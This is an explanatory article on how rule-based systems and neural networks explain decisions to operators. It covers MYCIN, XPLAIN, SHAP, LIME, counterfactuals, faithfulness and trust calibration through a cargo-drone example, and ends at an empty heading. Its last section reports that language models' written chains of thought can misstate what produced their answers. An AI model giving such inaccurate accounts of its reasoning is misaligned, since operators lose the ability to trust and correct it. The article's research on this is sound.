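# Transparency and performance in autonomous decision systems: how rules and neural networks explain themselves to operators

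## What is traded when a system must explain itself to its operator?

An autonomous decision system is a machine that chooses or recommends actions from data about a situation. Examples include collision-avoidance units in aircraft, driver-assistance software and programs that suggest a diagnosis to a doctor. Usually a person, called the operator, supervises the system and can accept, reject or override its decisions. To do this well, the operator needs some idea of why the system reached its conclusion, and how easy that is to explain depends on how the system decides. Some systems follow written rules that a person can read. Others use neural networks or huge optimised tables, which may make better decisions but contain no readable reasons.

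Every decision system follows a policy, which determines what the system will do for any combination of inputs. A machine can store the same policy in very different forms, and most of the difficulty in explaining its decisions comes from the form.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a cargo drone partway along its route must either continue to its destination or divert to a nearer landing site, which it can always reach. Its battery holds b percent of a full charge, and it needs at least 10 + w percent to reach its destination against a headwind of w knots. With b = 38 and w = 30, the drone is two points short of the 40 percent it needs and should divert. If the wind were 20 knots, it would need only 30 percent and should continue. A remote operator sees the system's recommendation and has a few seconds to accept or override it.

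In a rule-based system, the policy is a set of written if-then rules. The drone needs only one: divert if b < 10 + w, otherwise continue. An engineer can print that rule, a regulator can object to it, and the operator can redo the arithmetic. But real flights also depend on payload, temperature, gusts and the age of the battery cells, and a rule set that tries to cover them all gets long.

A neural network is a function learned by adjusting many numerical weights until the outputs fit the examples or score well in simulation. After training, the weights determine the network's behaviour, but no single weight means anything to a reader. A network trained on thousands of drone flights might follow exactly the policy b < 10 + w, or a better one that allows for gusts nobody thought to include in a rule. A reader could not tell which by looking at the weights.

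Performance is how well the decisions serve the stated objective, whether the measure is accuracy, reward, cost or risk. For the drone, it could be the share of flights that end in the right choice, or a score that weighs lost aircraft against late parcels. Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people ask for interpretable models when the formal objective does not match the real consequences of decisions. His example is a hiring algorithm, which should serve productivity, ethics and the law, although nobody knows how to optimise directly for the last two. The drone's objective might likewise leave out a crowded fairground beside the diversion site, and an operator who knows about it has a good reason to overrule the system even if it performs perfectly by its own measure.

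### Readable models, post-hoc explanations and status displays

People use the word "transparency" for at least three things, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

An interpretable model is small and plain enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. Lipton's strictest test, simulatability, requires that a person be able to work through every calculation in reasonable time, given the inputs and the model's parameters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses nearly the same test, and limits the depth of its decision trees (branching sequences of yes-or-no questions) so that they pass. A model's size matters as much as its type. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites the old finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, and Lipton points out that an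 unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton also notes that a tree may have far more branches than any one decision passes through. An operator might therefore easily follow a single decision of a system that nobody could hold in mind as a whole. This is the idea behind the rule trace, a record of the rules that led to one conclusion.

The second is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after an opaque model has made a decision. This appeals to designers because they can keep the opaque model and all of its performance. Lipton describes work by Krening and colleagues in which one model learned to choose actions for reward while another learned to put the situation into words, using explanations that human players had given. The second model learned what people say about such situations, but nothing in its training tied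 its sentences to the first model's calculations.

The third is a display of what the system is doing, which is often what researchers who study operators mean by transparency. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) includes a 2014 definition by Chen and colleagues, who defined transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand the machine's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes an interface based on the levels of their model, for a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. The first level showed the robot's current resources, the second its priorities, and the third the expected effect on its future resources.

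Displays at the higher levels include reasons, which a plain status display leaves out. A status display might accurately read "diverting, battery 38 percent, headwind 30 knots" and still leave the operator to guess whether the battery, the wind or something else caused the diversion. *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025) makes a similar distinction in robotics between transparency, which mostly covers what a robot is doing and how, and may let an observer infer why, and explanation, which also states why.

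Researchers do not agree on what "transparency" means. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) defines it as information about a system's internal workings and training data, which is nearly the opposite of a property of the screen. Claims that transparency helps, or that it reduces accuracy, are therefore hard to assess without knowing which meaning is intended. Adding a status display does not reduce a network's performance, because the network is unchanged, but replacing the network with a model short enough to read may reduce it considerably.

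### How an explanation can be clear and unfaithful

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A plausible explanation can easily be unfaithful. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the example of an image classifier that labels a picture "cat" because of texture patterns, while the explanation cites whiskers and a tail.

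Suppose the drone's network has learned the policy b < 10 + w exactly, and a post-hoc method explains the diversion at 38 percent with the sentence "battery under 40 percent". This explanation is short and sounds sensible, and at 30 knots it matches the network at every level of charge. But at 20 knots the network would continue on 38 percent, where the explanation implies a diversion. At 45 knots the flight needs 55 percent, so the network diverts at 50 percent. An operator who has learned the "40 percent rule" sees no reason for the diversion, overrides it, and loses the aircraft.

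*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a test for this kind of failure. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, so a tester can compare the observer's predictions with and without it. The "40 percent" sentence would fail as soon as the tester varied the wind. It must be possible for an explanation to fail the test, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a 2018 result by Adebayo and colleagues as the reason. If a method produces the same explanation after someone randomises the network's weights, it explains nothing about the network.

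An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model works. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions from race alone, but "because they are black" would be a false explanation of them. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use, when it inferred from its own approximate model that COMPAS depended on race.

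Rudin argues that if an explanation model agrees with the original 90 percent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and because the user cannot tell which, the user can trust neither model. This seems too strong. A designer can run both models on the case at hand and withhold the explanation whenever they disagree, although an explanation that matches the original's output may still give the wrong reasons for it. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that any explanation simpler than the model must lose something, and they propose grading how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks and ranges of inputs. By that standard, "battery under 40 percent" is a tolerable explanation near 30 knots but a dangerous one at 45.

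They are just as wary of models described as "inherently interpretable", a claim they think needs checking like any other. They cite attention mechanisms, network components that researchers thought revealed a model's reasoning until later experiments cast doubt on this.

A plausible but unfaithful explanation may well be the worst kind for an operator, because a garbled one at least makes the operator cautious. Jacovi and Goldberg reach the same conclusion about a judge who wrongly believes that an explanation reflects a risk model's reasoning.

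### Trust and reliance

How an operator uses an explanation is a separate question from whether the explanation is true. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, the observable act of taking its advice. Someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Trust calibration means matching the operator's trust to how reliable the system is in the case at hand. The idea came from research on people who run automated equipment at work. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds a condition from that research, that the system's trustworthiness must cause the operator's trust. Trust that comes from an attractive display is therefore not calibrated, even if the system is trustworthy.

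Calibration can fail through over-reliance, which is accepting the system's wrong decisions, or under-reliance, which is rejecting its right ones. Suppose the drone's wind sensor sticks at 20 knots while the true headwind is 30. With 38 percent in the battery, the system computes a need of 30 percent and recommends continuing. An operator who agrees has over-relied, and the drone comes down short of its destination. If the sensor works, the system recommends diverting, and an operator who continues anyway has under-relied, with the same result. An operator who has seen a weather report can detect the stuck sensor from the message "Continue: 38 percent available, 30 needed at 20 knots", but not from "continue" alone.

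High accuracy can hide an operator's overreliance on a system. If the system is right on 95 flights in 100, an operator who accepts everything is also right on 95 and catches none of the five errors. Raees and Papangelis regard that as compliance, not appropriate reliance, which requires telling good advice from bad. Better automation may make that distinction harder. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a conundrum in which the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively.

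### Why the operator needs a different explanation

Tomsett and colleagues argue that we should ask to whom a system is interpretable, and they sort people by role. Creators build the system and want to improve it. Examiners audit it or investigate accidents. Operators give the system inputs and read its outputs, while executors make the decision. The drone's operator is both an operator and an executor in this scheme. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, divides people similarly for safety-critical systems. Developers mainly need the logic of the whole model, end users need an account of individual decisions, and investigators need to know why a particular decision was made.

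An engineer working on the drone would want to see the policy for every combination of battery and wind, including what happens when a sensor fails, and could spend a week studying it. An auditor wants to be able to reconstruct the flight from records months later. An operator with only a few seconds left can't use either the full policy or the flight records.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) builds this difference into its 2024 guidance on machine learning. It separates the explanations that engineers, certifiers and investigators need from the "operational" ones that serve flight crews, air traffic controllers and maintenance staff. In time-critical situations EASA asks for concise explanations, because users cannot absorb long ones, but it warns that a very terse explanation may not give the user enough understanding to act. It also allows for explanations after the event,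 and it counts training before the flight as a latent form of explanation, since a trained operator can supply some of the reasons unaided. A draft successor, which EASA (2026) put out for comment until August 2026, extends the framework to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations whose human user is only remotely present, as the drone's operator is.

Shortening an explanation can make it less faithful to the system's reasoning. "Battery under 40 percent" is shorter than "38 percent available, 40 needed at 30 knots", but it misleads the operator when the wind changes because it omits the wind speed. A faithful explanation fits on one line when the policy has two inputs, but not when it has two hundred. The designer must then either leave things out of the explanation or simplify the policy until its reasons fit.

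### The two questions

The first question is how much performance, if any, simplifying the policy sacrifices. If a network that allows for gusts would choose better than the one-line rule, operators who use the rule give up that difference in performance in exchange for a policy they can read. Researchers disagree about whether there is usually such a loss. Rudin calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least where the data consist of meaningful, well-organised variables. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, report a continuing debate between that position and the belief that accuracy and explainability conflict.

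The second question is what explaining buys in better human decisions, and it can outweigh the first. Let p be the share of cases in which the system is right, r its operator's error recovery (the share of the system's wrong outputs that the operator replaces with the right answer), and u the share of right outputs that the operator wrongly overrides. The two together are then right in a share of cases equal to

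p(1 − u) + (1 − p)r.

In a hypothetical example, an opaque neural network is right 95 percent of the time and its operator corrects a tenth of its errors, while a readable rule set is right 93 percent of the time and its operator corrects half. If both operators also wrongly override 1 percent of good decisions, the final decision is right in about 94.6 percent of cases with the network and 95.6 percent with the rule set, even though the rule set is less accurate on its own. This advantage disappears if the operator corrects only about 35 percent of the rule set's errors.

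## How does a rule-based system explain a conclusion?

A rule-based system can explain a decision by printing the rules that produced it and the facts that made those rules apply. A program called an inference engine applies the rules to the facts of a case. When all of a rule's conditions hold, the rule fires, meaning the engine adds the rule's conclusion to its list of facts. That conclusion may then satisfy the conditions of another rule. The engine records these firings in a rule trace.

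The drone's one-line policy is too short to produce such a chain. Suppose its designers had instead written two rules, which only approximate the 10 + w percent that the flight really needs:

- R1: if the battery is below 40 percent and the headwind is above 5 knots, the energy reserve is inadequate.
- R2: if the energy reserve is inadequate and an alternate landing site is open, divert.

Unless the rules conclude that it should divert, the drone continues.

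### Forward and backward chaining

In forward chaining, the engine starts from the known facts and applies every rule it can until nothing new follows. Take a battery at 25 percent, a headwind of 20 knots and an open alternate site. R2 cannot fire at first, because nothing yet establishes that the reserve is inadequate, but R1 can. The trace reads:

1. Facts: battery 25 percent, headwind 20 knots, alternate site open.
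2. R1 fired, because 25 is below 40 and 20 is above 5. New fact: the energy reserve is inadequate.
3. R2 fired, because the reserve is inadequate (from R1) and the alternate site is open. New fact: divert.

A program can answer "why divert?" just by reading this list from the bottom up. The flight needs 30 percent, so the decision is also correct.

Backward chaining starts from the question, in this case whether the drone should divert. The engine finds R2, a rule with that conclusion, and treats R2's conditions as new goals. The facts already show whether the site is open, but only R1 can establish that the reserve is inadequate, so the engine checks R1 against the battery and wind readings. It fires the same two rules and reaches the same decision, but it also builds a chain of goals. If the wind sensor has failed and the engine has to ask the operator for the wind speed, it can use that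 chain to explain the request. The wind speed determines whether R1 applies, which determines whether there is a reason to divert.

### MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands

Stanford researchers developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. The program used backward chaining and asked the doctor a series of questions. The doctor could type WHY instead of answering. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how the program produced its replies.

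MYCIN built a "history tree" as it ran. Each node was a goal, such as identifying an organism, with a record of the questions and rules the program had tried and why any rule had failed. When a rule needed a fact that was not yet known, finding that fact became a new goal below the rule. The program could translate its rules into English because every rule was built from a library of 60 standard components, each of which had a phrase template with blanks to fill in, so a new rule made from the same components needed no new text.

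In one consultation, MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and the program moved one level up the tree, from the question to the rule that needed the answer. Its reply had four parts:

- the goal, which was to determine the organism's category;
- the conditions it had already established: the organism was gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen;
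- the condition still open, that the infection did not come from the hospital;
- the conclusion that would follow, "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" for a family of bacteria called Enterobacteriaceae.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number expressing how strongly the rule's authors would believe the conclusion if its conditions definitely held.

Asking WHY a second time moved up another level of the tree and returned the rule that used the category to identify the organism. HOW moved down the tree. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, it cited Rule 27. When asked about the staining result, it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the doctor had answered.

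Doctors could also ask why MYCIN had not reached a particular conclusion. The program then retrieved every rule that could have led to that conclusion and reported why none had applied. For example, only Rule 33 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, but it required a round organism and this one was a rod. The drone's rules allow the same kind of answer. At 35 percent and 3 knots, the drone continues because R2 requires an inadequate reserve. Only R1 could establish that the reserve was inadequate, and its wind condition was not met.

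An explanation built from the same rules that produced the decision is faithful almost by construction. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) contrasts such explanations with "canned text", sentences that programmers write in advance and attach to parts of the code, which can become wrong if someone changes the code without updating them. MYCIN had a small version of this problem. Its explanation program read the rules directly but relied on hand-written information about the inference engine. A change to the engine could have made MYCIN's account of its own procedure wrong, even though it still quoted every rule correctly.

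### A faithful explanation of a wrong decision

Now suppose the battery is at 35 percent and the headwind is 10 knots. R1 fires because 35 is below 40 and 10 is above 5. R2 fires because the reserve is inadequate and the alternate site is open. The drone diverts, and the trace accurately explains why. But the flight needed only 20 percent, so the drone would have reached its destination with 15 percent to spare.

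An operator who checks this trace will find no error, because it only shows that the system followed its rules. It omits the figure that would reveal the mistake, the 20 percent charge that the flight needs. The rules can also fail more dangerously, by letting the drone continue without enough charge. In a 45-knot headwind the flight needs 55 percent, but with 50 percent in the battery R1 does not fire and the drone continues. A faithful explanation of why it did not divert would be that its charge was not below R1's 40 percent threshold.

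Readable rules still have an advantage here. An engineer who compares R1 with the energy formula can find both faults in a minute and correct them. But the engineer needs to know how much energy the flight takes, which the rules leave out. The main critics of MYCIN-style explanation made a similar complaint about medicine.

### Clancey's criticism: missing reasons and missing strategy

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes an attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, through a tutoring program called GUIDON. Its developers had expected to apply MYCIN's explanation facility easily, and were surprised by how little it could do for a student. When a user asked WHY MYCIN had requested a piece of information, it gave the rule that needed the information and what that rule would conclude. It could not explain why the rule was true, or why it was pursuing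 that line of inquiry first.

One of Clancey's examples is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug is deposited in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but it contains only the age and the prohibition. MYCIN could apply the rule correctly without the reason. Unlike MYCIN, a doctor who knows the reason can break the rule when the infection might kill the child and stained teeth are the lesser harm.

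MYCIN's rules also did not record its diagnostic strategy. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected only the order in which people had entered the rules. It would ask about alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule was number 543. In other places the order did follow a medical plan. Rules for bacterial meningitis first checked that the patient had meningitis and then that it was bacterial, moving from the general diagnosis to the specific one. Nothing in the rules marked this order as deliberate, so MYCIN could not explain it.

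NEOMYCIN, a new system, fixed this problem by keeping the strategy separate from the medical facts. One of its strategic rules is to pursue any unusual causes of a suspected disease. A separate classification of diseases lists the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. This separation lets a program explain why it asks a question by citing the plan behind it. Building NEOMYCIN took many hours of consultation with the people who originally wrote the rules, because nobody had written down what each clause was for.

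### Swartout's repair: keeping the derivation

Swartout found the same problem in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of a heart drug. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows used the program and asked questions aloud, which Swartout tried to answer. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis, but the program could not give this reason. Its programmers had used that knowledge to write the code and had no need to include it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

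Swartout's system, XPLAIN, kept this knowledge by changing how the advisor came to be written. An automatic programmer derived the advisor's steps from two bodies of knowledge:

- The domain model contains causal facts. Too much calcium in the blood, too little potassium and a high level of digitalis can each contribute to a dangerous heart rhythm.
- The domain principles contain general methods. One is that if a finding and a drug can cause the same danger, a patient with that finding should get less of the drug.

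XPLAIN matched this principle against the model and found that high calcium and low potassium both fitted. It then wrote a dose-reduction step for each and stored the derivation. When the old advisor asked for the patient's calcium level and the user typed "why", it replied that it was beginning therapy, which involved checking sensitivities, and was now checking the one due to calcium. XPLAIN's replies gave the causal argument for reducing the dose and left out the program's bookkeeping, such as adding conditions to internal lists, which had filled the old traces. Swartout (1983) adds that most of the principles for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis would work for any drug, so only the causal facts would have to change.

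A stored reason could help the drone's operator correctly override an unnecessary diversion. Suppose the designers set the threshold at 40 percent because the flight needs that much battery at 30 knots, the strongest headwind they expected. An explanation that included the reason might read "Divert: battery 35 percent, below the 40 needed at 30 knots". An operator who sees that the wind is only 10 knots then has grounds to question the decision. An account of the system's strategy, as in NEOMYCIN, would be less useful here because the mistake is in the threshold, not the order of the checks.

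A stored justification can also be wrong. If the drone's cells have aged and the flight now takes more energy than the domain model implies, an automatic programmer will produce a bad rule and a coherent argument for it. In the 1970s, the MYCIN researchers thought of justifications as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By the time of *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) had come to see them as after-the-fact design rationales, which help people interpret and improve a rule but don't prove it right. XPLAIN's justifications have a somewhat stronger claim to be faithful, since the program derived its steps from them.

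### Where readability ends

People can lose track of a rule set as it grows, even when the rules come with reasons. Numerical thresholds often become obscure first. One MYCIN rule used a table that divided the protein level in a patient's spinal fluid into five bands, with breaks at 41, 100, 200 and 300, and gave each band its own certainty factors for several types of meningitis. The expert summarized it much more simply, saying that a value below 40 suggests a virus and one above 100 suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. Clancey doubts that a doctor new to MYCIN could have modified the table without first having it explained. TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, also relies on written rules with numerical thresholds.

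Exceptions also make rules harder to follow. In MYCIN, a rash of small spots was evidence for the bacterium Neisseria unless the patient had leukaemia, which can cause the rash by itself, or a second type of rash, which made a virus more likely. Both exceptions are medically sensible, but other clauses had nothing to do with medicine. A rule about alcoholic patients first checked that the patient was over 17 because its author assumed that younger patients would not be alcoholics. Someone reading the rule cannot distinguish this age check from a medical criterion.

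Rules can also conflict. Suppose the drone's designers add a third rule:

- R3: if the cargo is urgent medical supplies, continue.

With blood on board, 25 percent battery charge and a 20-knot headwind, R2 and R3 both apply but have incompatible conclusions. The engine needs a method of conflict resolution, such as preferring the rule that comes first, the more specific rule or the one with the higher priority. If R3 takes precedence, the drone continues and runs out of charge, because it needs 30 percent. A trace that lists only R3 would read "Continue: medical cargo". This would be accurate, but it would omit what the operator most needs to know, that the reserve was inadequate under another rule. A useful trace therefore has to include the overridden rules and the reason they were overridden.

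Rules that agree can still interact. Swartout points out that one digitalis rule reduces the dose for high calcium and another reduces it for low potassium, but neither determines whether a patient with both conditions should get one reduction or two. (The right answer in this case is two.)

Designers can avoid conflicts between rules by arranging them as a single if-then-else list, in which the system uses the first rule that matches. The reader then has to check that none of the first nine rules matches before relying on the tenth. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people interpreted separate if-then rules faster and more accurately than if-then-else lists. When separate rules overlap, however, the designer has to settle the conflicts in some other way.

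### Experiments on the size of rule sets

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how the size of a rule set affects the people who use it. They ran six experiments with 900 people recruited online, and invented rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. For each set of rules, participants had to predict the system's recommendation, check whether a given recommendation followed from the rules, or work out whether changing one fact would change the answer.

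Two of the experiments used rule sets of 2, 5 and 10 lines. After the researchers excluded people who failed the practice questions, 128 of the 300 recruits remained, and each answered 18 questions. Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, although this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two domains. The number of lines had no significant effect on accuracy.

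New concepts slowed people down much more. In a separate pair of experiments, each newly defined term in the rules added about six seconds. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept's definition wherever it was needed than when they named the concept and defined it on a separate line. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) had reported a similar pattern in an earlier study that used only the checking task. The drone's rules use a named concept of this kind, "energy reserve inadequate", so a single rule, "divert if the battery is below 40, the headwind is above 5 and an alternate site is open", might well be quicker to use.

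Long rule sets may make people less accurate as well as slower. The participants in the length experiments had all shown that they could do the task, had no deadline, and had been told to put accuracy ahead of speed. Lage and colleagues think these conditions made any difficulty show up as slower responses rather than more errors. They also cite a house-price experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people simulated longer explanations less accurately. At an estimated one second per line, going from 2 lines to 10 adds about eight seconds, which is more time than the drone's operator has. A trace helps because the operator reads only the rules that fired. It helps less when the operator asks what would happen if the wind dropped, since the answer may depend on rules that did not fire. Questions about a changed fact were also the hardest in the length experiments. They took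 14 to 21 seconds longer than simple prediction, and people got more of them wrong.

Very short rules seem easy to understand. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested compact rules for loan and fraud decisions, and 92 to 100 percent of the answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) limits its checklists to six rules so that clinicians can memorise them and use them at the bedside, although longer checklists predict better.

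Whether people can predict an algorithm's behavior depends on more than its size. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one of the algorithms, with no description of how it worked, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Participants predicted well even when the algorithm used a large language model, provided that it followed a single familiar concept and applied it as they would. When any of these conditions failed, their predictions were close to chance, even for algorithms that only counted words.

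R1 does not meet the last of these conditions. Most operators would take "energy reserve inadequate" to mean that the drone cannot reach its destination, but in R1 it means that the battery is below 40 percent and the headwind is above 5 knots.

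## How can a neural network's conclusion be explained?

Like a rule-based system, a neural network leaves a complete record of its calculation, but the record is of little use to an operator. Suppose a very small network scores the drone's situation as b − w, where b is the battery percentage and w is the headwind in knots. The drone diverts when the score is below 10, which is equivalent to the policy b < 10 + w. To get the score, the network calculates 2b + w and b + 2w and subtracts the second from the first. With a 25 percent charge and a 20-knot headwind, these values are 70 and 65, so the score is 5 and the drone diverts.

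An engineer can check every step and find no mistake, but nobody decides whether to divert by thinking about twice the battery charge plus the wind speed. Training might just as easily have produced the intermediate values 3b + w and 2b + 2w, which also differ by b − w. The record of the same flight would then contain 95 and 90, even though the policy would be the same.

In this example, a little algebra recovers the policy. A real network may have millions of weights, and it usually applies a nonlinear step after each layer, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, so the algebra no longer simplifies. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, attribute this kind of opacity to models having more parameters than a person can hold in short-term memory. Unless the designers have trained the network to work through named concepts, the explanation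 has to come from a separate method. Most such methods involve changing the network's inputs and observing how its output changes.

### Occlusion: which parts of the input mattered?

Occlusion hides part of the input and measures how much the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applies this to an image classifier. The researchers covered one patch of a photograph with a grey square, ran the network again and recorded the probability of the correct label. They then moved the square and repeated this across the whole picture. The results form a heatmap, on which the largest drops in probability mark the regions that mattered most.

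One photograph showed a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in one of the network's upper layers responded to text on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on the wheel. An engineer who looked only at that layer's activity would have wrongly concluded that the text mattered most.

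For the drone, hiding a reading means replacing it with a typical one. Suppose the average flight has a 30 percent charge and a 15-knot headwind, which gives a score of 15. Replacing the actual 25 percent charge with 30 percent raises the score from 5 to 10, and so does replacing the actual 20-knot headwind with 15 knots.

An occlusion heatmap depends on the size of the square used to cover parts of the image. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 to balance sharpness and smoothness, which is a judgement about how the map looks. Heatmaps also show where the important pixels are, but not how the network used them. In an example from Rudin, the heatmaps of one photograph for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

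### Shapley values: how did each input move the output from the average?

Occlusion changes one input at a time, so it can miss inputs that work together. Shapley values, originally a way to divide a team's winnings among its members, take every combination of inputs into account. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

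The calculation starts from the network's average output and reveals the actual inputs one by one, noting how much the expected output changes each time. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes for each input. For input i, the result is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

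The drone has two inputs, so there are two orders in which the readings can become known, and each order counts for half. The expected score is 15 when neither reading is known, 10 when only the battery is known (25 − 15), 10 when only the headwind is known (30 − 20), and 5 when both are known. In either order, each reading lowers the score by 5. The battery and the headwind are therefore each attributed −5, which accounts for the whole fall from 15 to 5.

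Lundberg and Lee also give a shortcut for a linear model with independent inputs, which is to multiply each input's weight by its distance from the average. This gives 1 × (25 − 30) for the battery and −1 × (20 − 15) for the headwind, again −5 each. They proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the actual output and the average.
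- A missing input gets zero.
- If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

These properties don't determine which average to use. If the same drone usually flew a route with a typical charge of 40 percent and a typical headwind of 20 knots, the average score would be 20. The attributions for the same flight would then be −15 for the battery and 0 for the headwind.

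Attributions get harder to read when inputs interact. Battery level and wind don't interact in the drone's score, because each knot of wind lowers the score by one point at any battery level, but they do interact in the decision to divert (1) or continue (0). For simplicity, this example replaces any unknown reading with its average. With the actual battery level of 25 percent and the average wind of 15 knots, the drone has exactly the charge it needs and continues. It also continues with the average battery level of 30 percent and the actual wind of 20 knots. Only the two actual readings together cause a diversion, so all of the change from 0 to 1 is attributed to whichever reading is revealed last. Averaged over both orders, each reading gets one half.

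On another flight, the drone has 20 percent charge and faces a 30-knot headwind. Either reading alone would cause a diversion, since the drone needs 25 percent charge at 15 knots and 40 percent at 30 knots. All of the change goes to whichever reading comes first, so averaging over both orders again gives each reading one half. The two flights get identical attributions, but the operator has different options. On the earlier flight, at 25 percent and 20 knots, returning either reading to its average would let the drone continue. At 20 percent and 30 knots, neither change alone would be enough, so occlusion would give both readings zero.

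Exact Shapley values are also hard to compute for networks with many inputs. Twenty inputs have over a million subsets, and Garouani and colleagues cite work on this difficulty even for fairly simple models, so software usually estimates the values from samples. Many methods also assume that the inputs are independent. A strong headwind drains a drone's battery, for example, so combining the wind from one flight with the battery charge from another can produce situations that never occur, and the network's output for them may mean little.

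### Local surrogates: how does the network behave near this case?

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the network on cases close to the one being explained. LIME, the best-known method for building one, generates many variations on the case, runs them through the network, and gives the most weight to those closest to the original. It then fits a small linear model to the results, minimising the weighted error plus a penalty for complexity.

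Near 25 percent charge and 20 knots, LIME would recover the drone's score exactly, with a weight of +1 for each percent of charge and −1 for each knot. These weights show how a small change in either input would affect the score. The Shapley values of −5 and −5 are the amounts each input contributed to the difference between this flight's score and the average.

If the network were curved, the surrogate would depend on how far the variations spread. It can also fail by varying too little. A method that looked only at flights near 30 knots might produce the rule "battery under 40 percent", the explanation that cost the drone earlier when the wind reached 45 knots. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weighting of nearby cases is a rule of thumb. They worked out the weighting that makes the same kind of regression return Shapley values, and named the resulting method Kernel SHAP. (A surrogate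 can also cover the whole policy, as in distillation, where a decision tree learns to imitate the network everywhere.)

### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the decision?

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. With 25 percent charge and a 20-knot headwind, the drone "would continue with battery 30, or headwind 15". Either change raises the score to 10, just enough to continue. The two values are also the average readings, but only by coincidence.

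A program finds a counterfactual by searching nearby inputs for one that changes the network's decision. Because the program has run the network on that input, the counterfactual correctly describes the network's behavior, however the network works internally. This is a considerable advantage over a heatmap or a surrogate.

However, there are usually many counterfactuals. A charge of 28 percent with an 18-knot headwind would also let the drone continue. To choose among them, the designer has to decide how many knots of wind equal one percent of charge, and which changes are possible. A drone can't recharge in flight, but it might find lighter wind at a lower altitude, so "headwind 15" is more useful to the operator than "battery 30". Garouani and colleagues think counterfactuals can give users something to act on but are less useful to developers, who need to know how to correct the model.

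### Reasons written by a language model

An operator can type any of these questions to a language model and get an answer in ordinary sentences. If the model also makes the decision, it might write "Divert: the battery is too low for this headwind", but this explanation may not describe the calculation behind the decision.

Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. These steps are more likely to be faithful than a reason written afterwards, because the model's later calculations use them as input. But they can still leave out something that affected the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in the written steps, never correct it in the text, and still give the right answer, although following the steps literally would lead to a different one.

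### Early sanity checks on saliency maps

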